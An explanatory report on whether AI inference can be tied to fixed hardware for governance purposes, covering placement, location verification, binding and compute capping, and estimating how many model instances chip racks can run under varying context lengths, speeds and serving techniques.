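# Can AI inference be tied to fixed physical hardware?

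## What it would mean to tie inference to hardware

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of computer code. Like training, the earlier process in which the model learns, it requires memory, electrical power and chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, but somebody has to make, ship and plug in each chip. Several groups in AI policy therefore hope to use chips to monitor or limit inference. If a government knows how many chips there are and who has them, it might also know, or limit, how many instances of a model can run at once. That hope depends on assumptions about how models use chips and what it means to tie a model to them.

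### What happens when a model runs

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. To start the model, an operator copies them from storage into the memory of a group of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how much inference the world's newest Nvidia chips could supply, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with one trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, more than any one of those chips can hold, so operators spread the weights over several chips connected by fast links. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of faults in the company's Claude service, describes models split across tens of chips or more.

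When a user asks a chatbot to shorten an email, software first splits the request into *tokens*, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each often a short word or part of one. In a stage called *prefill*, the model reads all of these tokens in parallel and stores what it computes about each one in chip memory. This store is the *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values"), which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to a private notebook. In the next stage, *decode*, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the whole model runs again to produce the next one, reading the KV cache and adding an entry to it each time. A 300-token reply takes about 300 of these steps.

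During decode, the chips spend most of their time reading data from memory, and the weights are a large part of that data. The chips can fetch the weights once per step and use them for every conversation in progress, so an operator has good reason to run many conversations together rather than load a separate set of weights for each user. One set of weights on one group of chips is a *replica*. Each stream of work on it, with its own context and KV cache, is an *instance*. The *batch size* is the number of instances a replica advances together at each step.

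A replica uses far more memory than an instance does. In Epoch AI's example, the weights take up 500 gigabytes once, while each user with 8,000 tokens of context adds about 0.28 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 chips can take on several hundred users before adding more stops raising its total output. Long contexts narrow this gap. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, explains that the memory an instance needs grows in proportion to the tokens it holds. Writers on AI policy often speak of "copies" of a model without saying whether they mean the file, a replica or an instance. The difference matters here because one file can start fifty replicas, which together can carry many thousands of instances.

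A model's weights are not specific to any particular chip. A portable drive can hold a 500-gigabyte file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on any chips with enough memory between them and software that translates the model's arithmetic into their own instructions. Anthropic (2026) said that it trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google (TPUs) and Nvidia, and that customers can get it through the three largest cloud companies. Supporting different chips takes considerable engineering, and mistakes can affect the output. In August 2025, for example, a misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Anthropic aims to give users the same quality on all of these chips, and most users have no way to tell which ones produced their answers.

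### Four meanings of "tied"

If a model can start on any suitable chips, people have to add any tie between it and particular chips. They can do this in at least four ways, which people discussing the subject tend to conflate. A company that serves one chatbot from two data centres, in Canada and Malaysia, can serve as an example.

*Placement* means that the operator decides which machines handle which requests. The company might set its software so that Canadian customers' requests go only to the Canadian site. Providers already sell this kind of control. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Data residency* describes a setting that a customer can attach to each request. The value "us" keeps inference on machines in the United States, at 1.1 times the standard price on recent models, and the default, "global", allows any region where the company has capacity. Anthropic reports where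 inference ran in a field of the reply, so a customer who relies on that field is trusting the company. Operators can also get placement wrong by accident. The 2025 postmortem describes a routing error that sent some requests for one Claude model to servers set up for much longer contexts, affecting 16 per cent of that model's requests in the worst hour.

So the chatbot company can have perfect placement without tying inference to hardware in any other way. Outsiders have only the company's word that the Canadian chips are in Canada. The weights would run equally well on rented machines in a third country, and nothing limits how heavily any of the chips are used.

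*Location* means that someone can show that a chip is in a given place without relying on the operator's word. An inspector might visit the Malaysian site, count the chips and leave cameras behind. She would then know that the chips are in Malaysia, but not whether they were running the chatbot, another model or nothing. Her evidence of their location would hold even if the company had no fixed placement and could send excess requests to whichever country had spare capacity.

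*Binding* means that the model works only on particular chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions, among other ways to attempt this, encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. If the company did this for the chips at its two sites, a thief who copied the file could not use it. But the company could move the Malaysian chips somewhere else and keep serving the chatbot. Binding would still hold, even though nobody could say where the chips were. Each chip could also run as many instances as its memory and speed allowed.

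*Capping* means limiting how much computation a chip can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip operates only while it holds a valid licence. If each licence covered a fixed amount of computation, the company's chips would stop once they had used it up, whether they were in Canada, in Malaysia or on the ship, and whichever model they were running. But the company could copy its weights onto chips without this mechanism and serve the chatbot from those.

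### Who wants a limit, and why

Export control officials have the most immediate interest in tying inference to hardware. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restriction. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. Officials first need to know where the chips are, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exploring location features on chips for this purpose. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act, which is not yet law, would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism for location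 tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Officials also have to consider who is using a chip, though, because a customer in China can use chips in Malaysia over the internet. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a rule on this kind of remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives a company with headquarters in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP). TPP is the measure of chip power in US export rules, calculated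 as operations per second scaled by the bit length of the numbers. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equal to about 760 of them. Linked data centres that share work are counted together. The licence requirement can also arise after the sale, if a data centre begins to serve such a customer with chips it already has.

Treaty designers start instead with governments that have agreed to restrict some kind of AI but do not trust each other to comply. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping such an agreement. Chips appeal to them because the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. O'Gara and colleagues add that chips are physical and suppliers can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share worldwide. Ansari (2026),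 in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarizes the usual case, which is that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Most of this thinking has been about training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveys the thresholds that governments have adopted or proposed and finds none that places a duty on inference. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but doesn't count the computing the model uses afterwards. This omission matters more now that developers get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A treaty that counted only training could miss a good part of what makes a system powerful.

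A third group worries about the running models themselves. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) points out that the chips used to train a leading model can run it once training ends. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that they could run "millions" of copies at once. Ord calls the number of copies "a key parameter for AI governance" because it affects how large an impact a new model can have on the day it is ready. The number also depends on how much inference the model uses per task. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle a hundredth as many tasks.

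Someone who wants to be sure that no running copy is helping to make a weapon, or that every copy runs under certain safety measures, needs more than a total. Scher and Thiergart set two conditions: an overseer must know of every running copy, and every copy it knows of must be under the intended oversight. Hardware helps mainly with the first. If an overseer can account for the work of every chip able to run the model, no chips are left to run a copy it doesn't know about. A complete list of chips would not meet the second condition, which requires something that acts on the work itself, such as a filter on the model's inputs and outputs, and some assurance that the operator has not switched the filter off.

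### The argument in five premises

These groups want different things, but the strongest version of what they all hope for is that an authority that controls a stock of chips can cap how many instances of a given model run at once. The argument for this needs five premises.

1. A known stock of chips implies an upper bound on the number of instances.
2. The model runs only on those chips.
3. Outsiders can obtain proof of the chips' identity and place.
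4. Outsiders can obtain proof of what the chips are running, or can cap it.
5. Few chips capable of running the model lie outside the rule.

Premise 1 converts a count of chips into a count of running replicas and instances. This requires figures for the model's size, the length of its contexts and the speed its users will accept. Premise 2 is that the model is bound to the hardware, which the argument needs because the weights are a file that can be copied. Premise 3 covers each chip's location and identity. Identity matters because an inspector who cannot tell one chip from another may count the same one twice or miss a substitution.

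Premise 4 is needed because AI chips are general-purpose. A chip a government has approved for one model can run another, or train a new one, unless somebody can check or limit its work. *Capping* here means limiting that work, which differs from limiting how many chips a company may own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between "FLOP caps", which restrict the total operations an actor may use in a period, and "hardware caps", which restrict the chips it may own and use. Under a hardware cap alone, an actor can get more computation by running its chips for longer.

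Premise 5 concerns *coverage*, the share of all the hardware able to run a given model that a rule reaches. Coverage and premise 2 can partly substitute for each other. If a model worked only on listed chips, other chips would not matter for that model, however many there were. If the rule reached every capable chip in the world, a stolen copy of the weights could not run anywhere undetected. Scher and Thiergart's options for knowing where inference happens include both routes: keeping the weights inside a guarded data centre, and placing nearly all AI chips under an authority that can restrict what they run. The first route is unavailable from the day of release for an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download and run, so control depends entirely on coverage.

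Placement is not among the premises because it is the operator's decision, and the argument is meant to work even when the operator would rather break the limit. It is, however, the only one of the four ties that customers can routinely buy today.

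## How many instances a fixed set of chips can run

The argument for a hardware limit assumes that a known stock of chips implies an upper bound on the number of instances. This can largely be checked with arithmetic, much of which Epoch AI has done. In its May 2026 model, Epoch calculates how many tokens per second one rack of chips can produce, checks the result against benchmarks and multiplies by the number of racks.

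The rack is a GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 chips with fast links. Together the chips have 13.4 terabytes of memory. They can read that memory at 576 terabytes per second and perform 720 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. In Epoch AI's main example, the rack runs Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

### How long a rack takes to answer

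During inference, chips do arithmetic and also move data between their memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. They can do both at once, so Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

time = max(compute time, data-movement time)

In prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data. Kimi K2.6 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that much of it is split into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. A token therefore uses about 32 billion of the trillion weights, and each weight used requires one multiplication and one addition. *Attention*, the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it, adds more arithmetic. For 8,000 tokens, the total comes to about one millisecond of the rack's time per user. Data movement adds little because the rack reads the 500 gigabytes of weights only once for the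 whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, and writing one user's KV cache takes 0.0005 milliseconds.

Decode spends more time reading memory than doing arithmetic, because each step handles only one token per user. Over the 1,000 steps of a reply, the rack spends 868 milliseconds reading the weights, whether it is serving ten users or a thousand. A single token needs only a few experts, but a large batch needs nearly all of them. Reading the KV caches adds about half a millisecond per user over the same steps.

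Operators can take advantage of this mismatch. While the rack is busy reading memory for one batch's decode, its arithmetic circuits have spare time, and they can start on the next batch's prefill. Engineers call this *chunked prefill*. With it, a full cycle of prefill and decode for a batch of B users takes about

max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds,

where the first term is all the arithmetic and the second is all the data movement. The two are equal when B is 869. Below that number, one more user adds only half a millisecond to the cycle and 1,000 tokens to the output, so the rack's total output per second rises. Above it, each new user adds 1.5 milliseconds, total output stays flat at about 667,000 tokens per second, and everybody's reply slows down. So throughput stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users. With contexts of 25,000 tokens it stops at about 130, because the work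 of attention grows with the square of the context length and the rack runs out of arithmetic sooner.

Real racks do worse than this. Epoch AI estimated the shortfall by fitting its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an independent benchmark covering many kinds of chip and serving software. In the best fit, chips achieved 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. These corrections lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

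That number is an extrapolation, since the largest benchmark runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, though it seems about right. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results, lists 486,141 tokens per second on the same type of rack for DeepSeek R1, another large mixture-of-experts model. The figure of 870 users is less certain because it was calculated for the ideal rack. Epoch AI notes that a fixed delay at each step raises the most efficient batch size, because more users can share the delay.

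### From tokens to instances

The rack can run many more than 870 instances if each runs slower, but adding instances beyond 870 doesn't increase total output. With 870 users, the ideal rack gives each of them more than 750 tokens per second, far faster than anyone reads. Epoch AI assumes that users will accept 35, which is close to the speeds it found on several leading services. Dividing 400,000 tokens per second by 35, both Epoch AI's figures, gives about 11,400 instances, a number Epoch AI doesn't publish itself.

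Memory is a separate limit on the number of instances. The rack has 12.9 terabytes left after loading the weights. An instance with an 8,000-token context needs 0.28 gigabytes of KV cache, so about 46,000 would fit, or somewhat fewer in practice because the serving software also needs memory. Each would get fewer than 9 tokens per second, which is slow for a chatbot but roughly human speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, a little over 8 tokens per second. An operator who wanted a large workforce and accepted this slower speed could run four times as many instances as at chatbot speed.

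The number of instances on a rack therefore can't exceed the smaller of two quantities:

- throughput ÷ speed per instance
- (memory − weights) ÷ cache per instance

Both shrink as contexts grow. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the later GB300 racks, which together held about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The table applies the same two divisions to Epoch AI's estimates of the racks' total output.

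| Context per instance | Cache per instance | Instances that fit in one GB200 rack's memory | Output of all 48,000 racks | Instances on all racks at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 46,000 | 20 billion tokens/s | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.88 GB | 15,000 | 6 billion tokens/s | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | 500 million tokens/s | 14 million |

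The count varies by a factor of 40 across the rows, even though the chips and the model are the same in each. These totals will also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity for a fixed model and context length to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year as companies install more and better chips.

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures instance counts directly. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents, with contexts averaging about 27,000 tokens, and adds more sessions until replies become too slow. NVIDIA reports that one GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents at once running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a target of 30 tokens per second, which would be about 4,100 agents for a rack of 72 chips. The middle row of the table implies almost the same number at that speed. The match is partly luck, because the agents in the test ran a different model, reused most of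 their context and paused between turns. Still, it suggests that the calculation isn't wildly off.

The same test supported only 1.4 agents per chip on the H200, a chip from the previous generation. The newer chip supported 41 times as many, a much larger gap than the difference in the two chips' arithmetic speed. The main reason is that the H200 has too little memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), an article on a benchmark built from real coding sessions, found that H200s could serve a version of this model to a few users but lacked the memory to serve many. A limit that counts chips would have to weight them by type, and the usual weights reflect only arithmetic speed.

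In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index measures how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens of stored context, and rates a GB300 at eight times an H200. The index describes potential throughput, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, real GB300s achieved about half of what it predicted. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The US threshold for rented computing power uses TPP, which leaves out memory, so two data centres just under the threshold could run very different numbers of agents.

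### Fewer copies, faster copies

An operator can also run fewer instances at higher speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from November 2026 benchmark results for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,928 tokens per second, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, a system of the same class produced 804 tokens per second in total, but each user got 161. The first token also arrived sooner, within 0.2 seconds in nine cases out of ten, compared with 9.2 seconds under the heavy load.

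Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how far this trade could go. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and it imagines a company with 1,000 specialized inference chips, each worth about 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in memory speed. The company wants to run a model with ten trillion weights. (Dean's terms need translating: an "instance" in the forecast is a replica, and a "copy" is an instance.)

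To run as many copies as possible, the company puts one replica on each chip. The weights take 5 terabytes at 4 bits each, and 11 terabytes remain for KV caches after other uses of memory. Dean assumes contexts of 20,000 tokens and a cache of about 25 gigabytes per copy, so each chip holds 440 copies and the 1,000 chips hold 440,000. At every step, a chip has to read the weights and all the caches, which total 16 terabytes. It can do that 45 times a second, so each copy runs at 45 tokens per second.

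To get speed instead, the company spreads each replica over ten chips and gives it only ten copies to serve, for a total of 100 replicas and 1,000 copies. The ten chips read their weights and caches in parallel, and each copy runs at 1,350 tokens per second. That is 30 times as fast as before, but the company now runs 439,000 fewer copies, and total output falls from nearly 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

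Dean's chips don't exist, and the 1,350 figure assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Adding chips to a replica shortens the time each chip spends reading its share of the weights, but the chips must exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model, and these exchanges take longer as the group grows. Beyond a certain size, adding another chip slows the replica. In Erdil's model, the top speed on H100s is 189 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, using 24 chips, and 106 tokens per second for GPT-4, using 460 chips.

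Top speed depends on the kind of chip. Nvidia's LP30, which it obtained through a deal with the chip company Groq, keeps the weights in a small, very fast memory on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a system of these chips produced 3,431 tokens per second for a single request to Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights. But an LP30 holds only about half a gigabyte, so Gemma's weights alone take up 62 of them, and a large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand. Seventy-two LP30s can hold Gemma and little else, while the same number of GB200 chips can hold a trillion weights and tens of thousands of conversations.

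The trade between copies and speed weakens a limit on instances. A thousand copies running at 1,350 tokens per second each produce as many tokens in a day as 30,000 copies at 45. If limited to 1,000 copies, the company could run them at the faster speed and still get a good deal of work done, some of it sooner than before.

### What counts as one instance

So far, "instance" has meant a stream of tokens that never stops. Agents now make up much of the demand for inference, but they don't produce tokens continuously, and it isn't always obvious how to count them.

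A coding agent produces no tokens while it waits for a set of tests to finish, but operators usually keep its KV cache in chip memory so that it can resume at once. If the agents on Epoch AI's rack spent half their time waiting, the rack could run about 22,900 of them at 35 tokens per second, twice the earlier number, and the caches would still fit. With longer contexts, memory would run out first. In the tests that Quilici and colleagues describe, half of the requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro had more than 88,000 tokens of input. When 384 sessions ran at once on eight B300 chips, their caches totaled about 43 million tokens, slightly more than the chips could hold.

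The operator then has to move some caches to a server's ordinary memory or a disk. An instance whose cache is stored there uses no chip memory and no chip time. A petabyte of disk space would hold about 3.6 million caches of 8,000 tokens each. The operator could also delete the cache and keep only the text, because prefill can rebuild the cache in about one millisecond of the ideal rack's time. So the number of chips doesn't usefully limit how many instances a company can keep in storage, ready to continue.

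An operator can serve more instances than the chips can run at once by swapping them in and out of memory. Suppose the rack runs 11,400 instances for a minute, stores them, loads another 11,400, and rotates through ten groups this way. It would serve 114,000 instances at an average of 3.5 tokens per second each, less the time lost in swapping, but an inspector would count only 11,400 at any one moment. Swapping doesn't raise the rack's total output, so output is much easier to limit than the number of instances.

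Roles also complicate counting instances. A single instance can draft a plan, criticize it and then write the code, all in one stream with one KV cache. Or a main agent can hand these jobs to sub-agents, each with a fresh context. Quilici and colleagues found that such sub-agents arrive in bursts, so a session may go from one instance to six within a minute. A strict cap on instances wouldn't prevent this work, because an operator could have one instance do the sub-agents' jobs in turn. The work would take longer, because one stream writes its tokens one after another, and the longer context would make each token take somewhat more computation.

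People who worry about the number of copies often mean something like the number of workers, which is even harder to derive from hardware. Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers started from about 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI's GPT-5. It assumed that a human thinker gets through 240,000 tokens a day, and at that rate GPT-5's output equals about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and one million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of that range comes from not knowing how many tokens a day's work takes, and only part of it from uncertainty about OpenAI's chips.

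### More instances from the same chips

A given set of chips can run more instances as methods improve, even with a fixed speed, a fixed context length and an agreed way of counting them.

One way to run more instances is to store numbers less precisely. Kimi K2.6 would fill 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, instead of 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the rack would need about 3.5 milliseconds to read it at each step instead of 0.87. Erdil explains that lower precision also speeds up the arithmetic on chips that support the shorter format, and that it can shrink the KV cache. Epoch AI's example already assumes 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. If the operator could also store the cache in 4 bits, the rack's memory would hold about 92,000 instances instead of 46,000. Past some point, lower precision makes the model's answers worse, which limits how many instances this method can add.

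*Speculative decoding* gets more tokens out of each reading of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It accepts each guess with a probability that depends on how likely the two models thought that token was. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a token of its own. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the draft model proposes γ tokens and the large model accepts each with probability α, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

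(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α).

With four guessed tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, speculative decoding produces almost three tokens each time the weights are read. Erdil estimates that it raises the throughput of Llama 3 70B by 66 per cent and doubles that of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times and includes the method in its figure of 400,000.

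The gain depends heavily on speed, because the method helps only while the chips are waiting for memory. On a rack already full of slow instances, arithmetic is the bottleneck and the method helps little. At high speeds, the gain can be large. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that, at 150 tokens per second per user, a version of the method cut the cost of a million tokens on GB300s from about $2.35 to $0.11, with no measurable loss of accuracy. On a fixed set of chips, that would mean about 21 times as many instances at that speed.

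Ordinary software engineering adds to this. In February 2026, IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* reported Nvidia's claim that better software had made GB200 chips already in use up to five times as fast as four months earlier on work that needs quick replies. Quilici and colleagues describe a single change to the order in which a server schedules prefill and decode that raised output by 141 per cent, although users waited longer for the first token (a median of 59 seconds, up from 36.5). SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a new program for running models that reached 500 tokens per second per user on one server of B200 chips, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack with conventional software. Most of these figures are best cases from companies and engineers promoting their own work, and the gains can't simply be multiplied together, but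 none of them required buying more chips.

Arithmetic speed limits how far this can go with one model. Each token Kimi K2.6 generates takes about 64 billion operations on its weights. A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion operations per second, so it could produce at most about 11 million tokens per second, even if it did nothing else and wasted no time. That is 28 times Epoch AI's realistic estimate. Speculative decoding doesn't avoid this limit, because the large model still has to process every token it accepts.

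Replacing the model does get round this limit. Developers often use *distillation*, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it keeps much of the larger one's skill. Dean forecasts that the most intelligent model will shrink from ten trillion weights to two trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable, but this assumes that AI will by then be doing most of the research. Model design already has a large effect. For the same type of GB200 rack, NVIDIA's benchmark page lists 15,462 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its weights for every token, and 879,542 with gpt-oss 120B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model. The Llama test uses long documents, which accounts for some of the gap.

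The effect of this on a cap depends on the rate of improvement at constant skill. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, but those figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, and found that about a threefold improvement per year remained.

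If that rate carried over to instance counts, a rack that can run 11,400 instances at a given skill level this year could run about 34,000 next year and 103,000 the year after. To hold the number steady, a government would have to remove two thirds of the remaining chips every year. The estimate comes from prices on a handful of benchmarks, so the true rate for any particular use could be quite different. But even at half that rate, a cap on the number of chips would be badly out of date within a few years.

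### What the first premise can support

For a given model and method of running it, a known stock of chips can produce only so many tokens per second, and an outsider can estimate that limit to within perhaps a factor of two or three. The chips set a definite limit on the number of instances only if the speed of each instance, its context length and the size of the model are also fixed. For example, "no more than 11,400 instances per rack" is a reasonable limit for Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second with 8,000-token contexts, but it is wrong as a general limit for the rack.

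A regulator could calculate the limit by assuming the slowest useful speed, the shortest context, the smallest model with the skill in question and the best software anyone might write. That limit would be hard to exceed, but so high that it would rule out very little. Alternatively, the regulator could set the limit in tokens per second for a named model and let the operator decide how to divide them. This would avoid the arguments about paused agents and sub-agents, but the limit would still need revision whenever a smaller model became as capable as the named one.

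A fixed set of chips puts a firmer limit on whether someone can run a large model at all than on how many instances they can run. Kimi K2.6's weights alone would fill the memory of nearly three GB200 chips, so a person with one such chip can't run it at a useful speed. But the minimum number of chips also falls as models shrink, and some useful models already fit on a laptop.

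## How inference compute is allocated, shared and metered

The counts so far assume that each rack runs one model for one group of users. In practice, a request can go to any of many replicas, sometimes in several countries, and a chip may serve a different model or company from one hour to the next. Enforcing a hardware limit requires knowing which chips a model is using and how much of each, and the way operators share chips makes that harder to find out.

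### From a user to a chip

Suppose someone in Toronto asks the chatbot, whose company has data centres in Canada and Malaysia, to shorten an email. The request first reaches a *gateway*, a server that checks which account sent it and whether the account is within its *rate limit*. Providers usually set this limit in requests or tokens per minute. An account allowed 60,000 tokens per minute might have an allowance that refills by 1,000 tokens every second, up to a maximum, and the gateway rejects requests that arrive when the allowance is used up.

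The gateway then chooses a region. It normally picks Canada but can send the request to Malaysia if the Canadian chips are busy. The longer trip adds a fraction of a second to a reply that takes several seconds to write. Within the region, a *load balancer* chooses a replica, typically one with a short queue or one that still holds the KV cache from earlier in the same conversation. A scheduler on the replica then adds the request to the batch. Modern serving software can do this at every step, so the batch changes constantly as some users' replies end and other users' requests join.

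The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its own system in early 2025. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), a server passes each request to load balancers for two separate services, one for prefill and one for decode. An instance therefore starts on one group of chips, then moves with its KV cache to another group to write its reply. Over 24 hours, the system read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion. For 56 per cent of the tokens it read, it reused a KV cache already stored on disk instead of computing it again.

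Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's account, reports that the service used 226.75 servers on average and 278 at its peak, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A prefill server read 73,700 tokens per second, including tokens whose cache came from disk, and a decode server wrote 14,800. Dividing the day's token totals by these rates gives about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which together nearly equal the reported average.

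Others can reproduce DeepSeek's inference design on different chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, did so on 12 servers with a total of 96 H100s in a commercial cloud. With 2,000-token inputs, the system processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second per server. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so the team needed only the chips and the software.

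### Keeping the chips busy

Demand for a chatbot rises and falls over the day, and idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones. Operators therefore use *autoscaling*, software that changes the number of replicas automatically. A simple version starts another replica when queues grow past a set length and shuts one down when they have been short for a while. But a new replica can't serve requests until its chips have loaded the weights. Loading a 500-gigabyte file over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes at least 40 seconds, which is long enough for users to notice.

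One remedy is to predict demand. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system for cloud companies that forecasts traffic in each region from past patterns and starts replicas ahead of time. When demand jumps unexpectedly, the system sends requests to another region while it adjusts. In a test on a week of real Microsoft traffic, with more than 10 million requests to four models across three regions, the system cut GPU-hours by 25 per cent. An operator with a fixed number of chips could use the same saving to handle about a third more requests.

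According to Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when fewer people were using its models. An inspector who saw one of those servers running inference in the afternoon would learn little about what it did at night.

Operators can also divide a single chip. Nvidia's *Multi-Instance GPU* feature splits one data-centre GPU into as many as seven parts, called instances, each with its own share of the memory and arithmetic circuits, so several customers can run small models on it without interfering with one another. Alternatively, several programs can take turns on the whole chip. This is more flexible, but one customer's heavy use can slow down the others.

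Cloud marketplaces have a harder sharing problem. They may offer hundreds of models, most of which get few requests, but each model's weights must be in chip memory when a request arrives. Giving every model its own chips would leave many of them idle. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports highly uneven demand across models on Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio marketplace and describes a system the company developed for it. The system can switch models between one token and the next, whereas ordinary autoscaling waits for a model to finish its replies before replacing it. It pauses a model partway through its replies, moves their KV caches out of chip memory, loads a second model and runs that for a while before switching back.

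According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, Alibaba Cloud's system reduced the number of chips needed from 1,192 to 213 in a trial lasting several months. The chips were H20s, a less powerful type that Nvidia designed for China. Alibaba Cloud (2025) said it was already using the core technology in Model Studio. *Prism*, by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, takes a related approach in which models share a GPU and software shifts memory between them as demand changes.

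Pooling of this kind does little for a popular model, whose replicas are full most of the time and have little idle time to share. Pooling matters for a hardware limit because the model in a chip's memory can change from one minute to the next. A list that assigns each chip to a model would be out of date almost immediately, unless the operator gave up pooling and bought several times as many chips.

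### What a customer can fix by contract

Customers can opt out of some of this movement. Anthropic lets them keep inference in the United States for 1.1 times the standard price. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to models from several developers, lets customers choose whether to let requests go to any region with capacity or keep them within one part of the world.

A calculation suggests why restricting the region costs more. Suppose the chatbot company needs 100 racks for its Canadian users by day and 40 by night, and the same for its Malaysian users, whose day falls during the Canadian night. The company needs 200 racks if every request has to stay in its own country, but only 140 if requests can go to either site. A customer who insists on one region reduces that saving.

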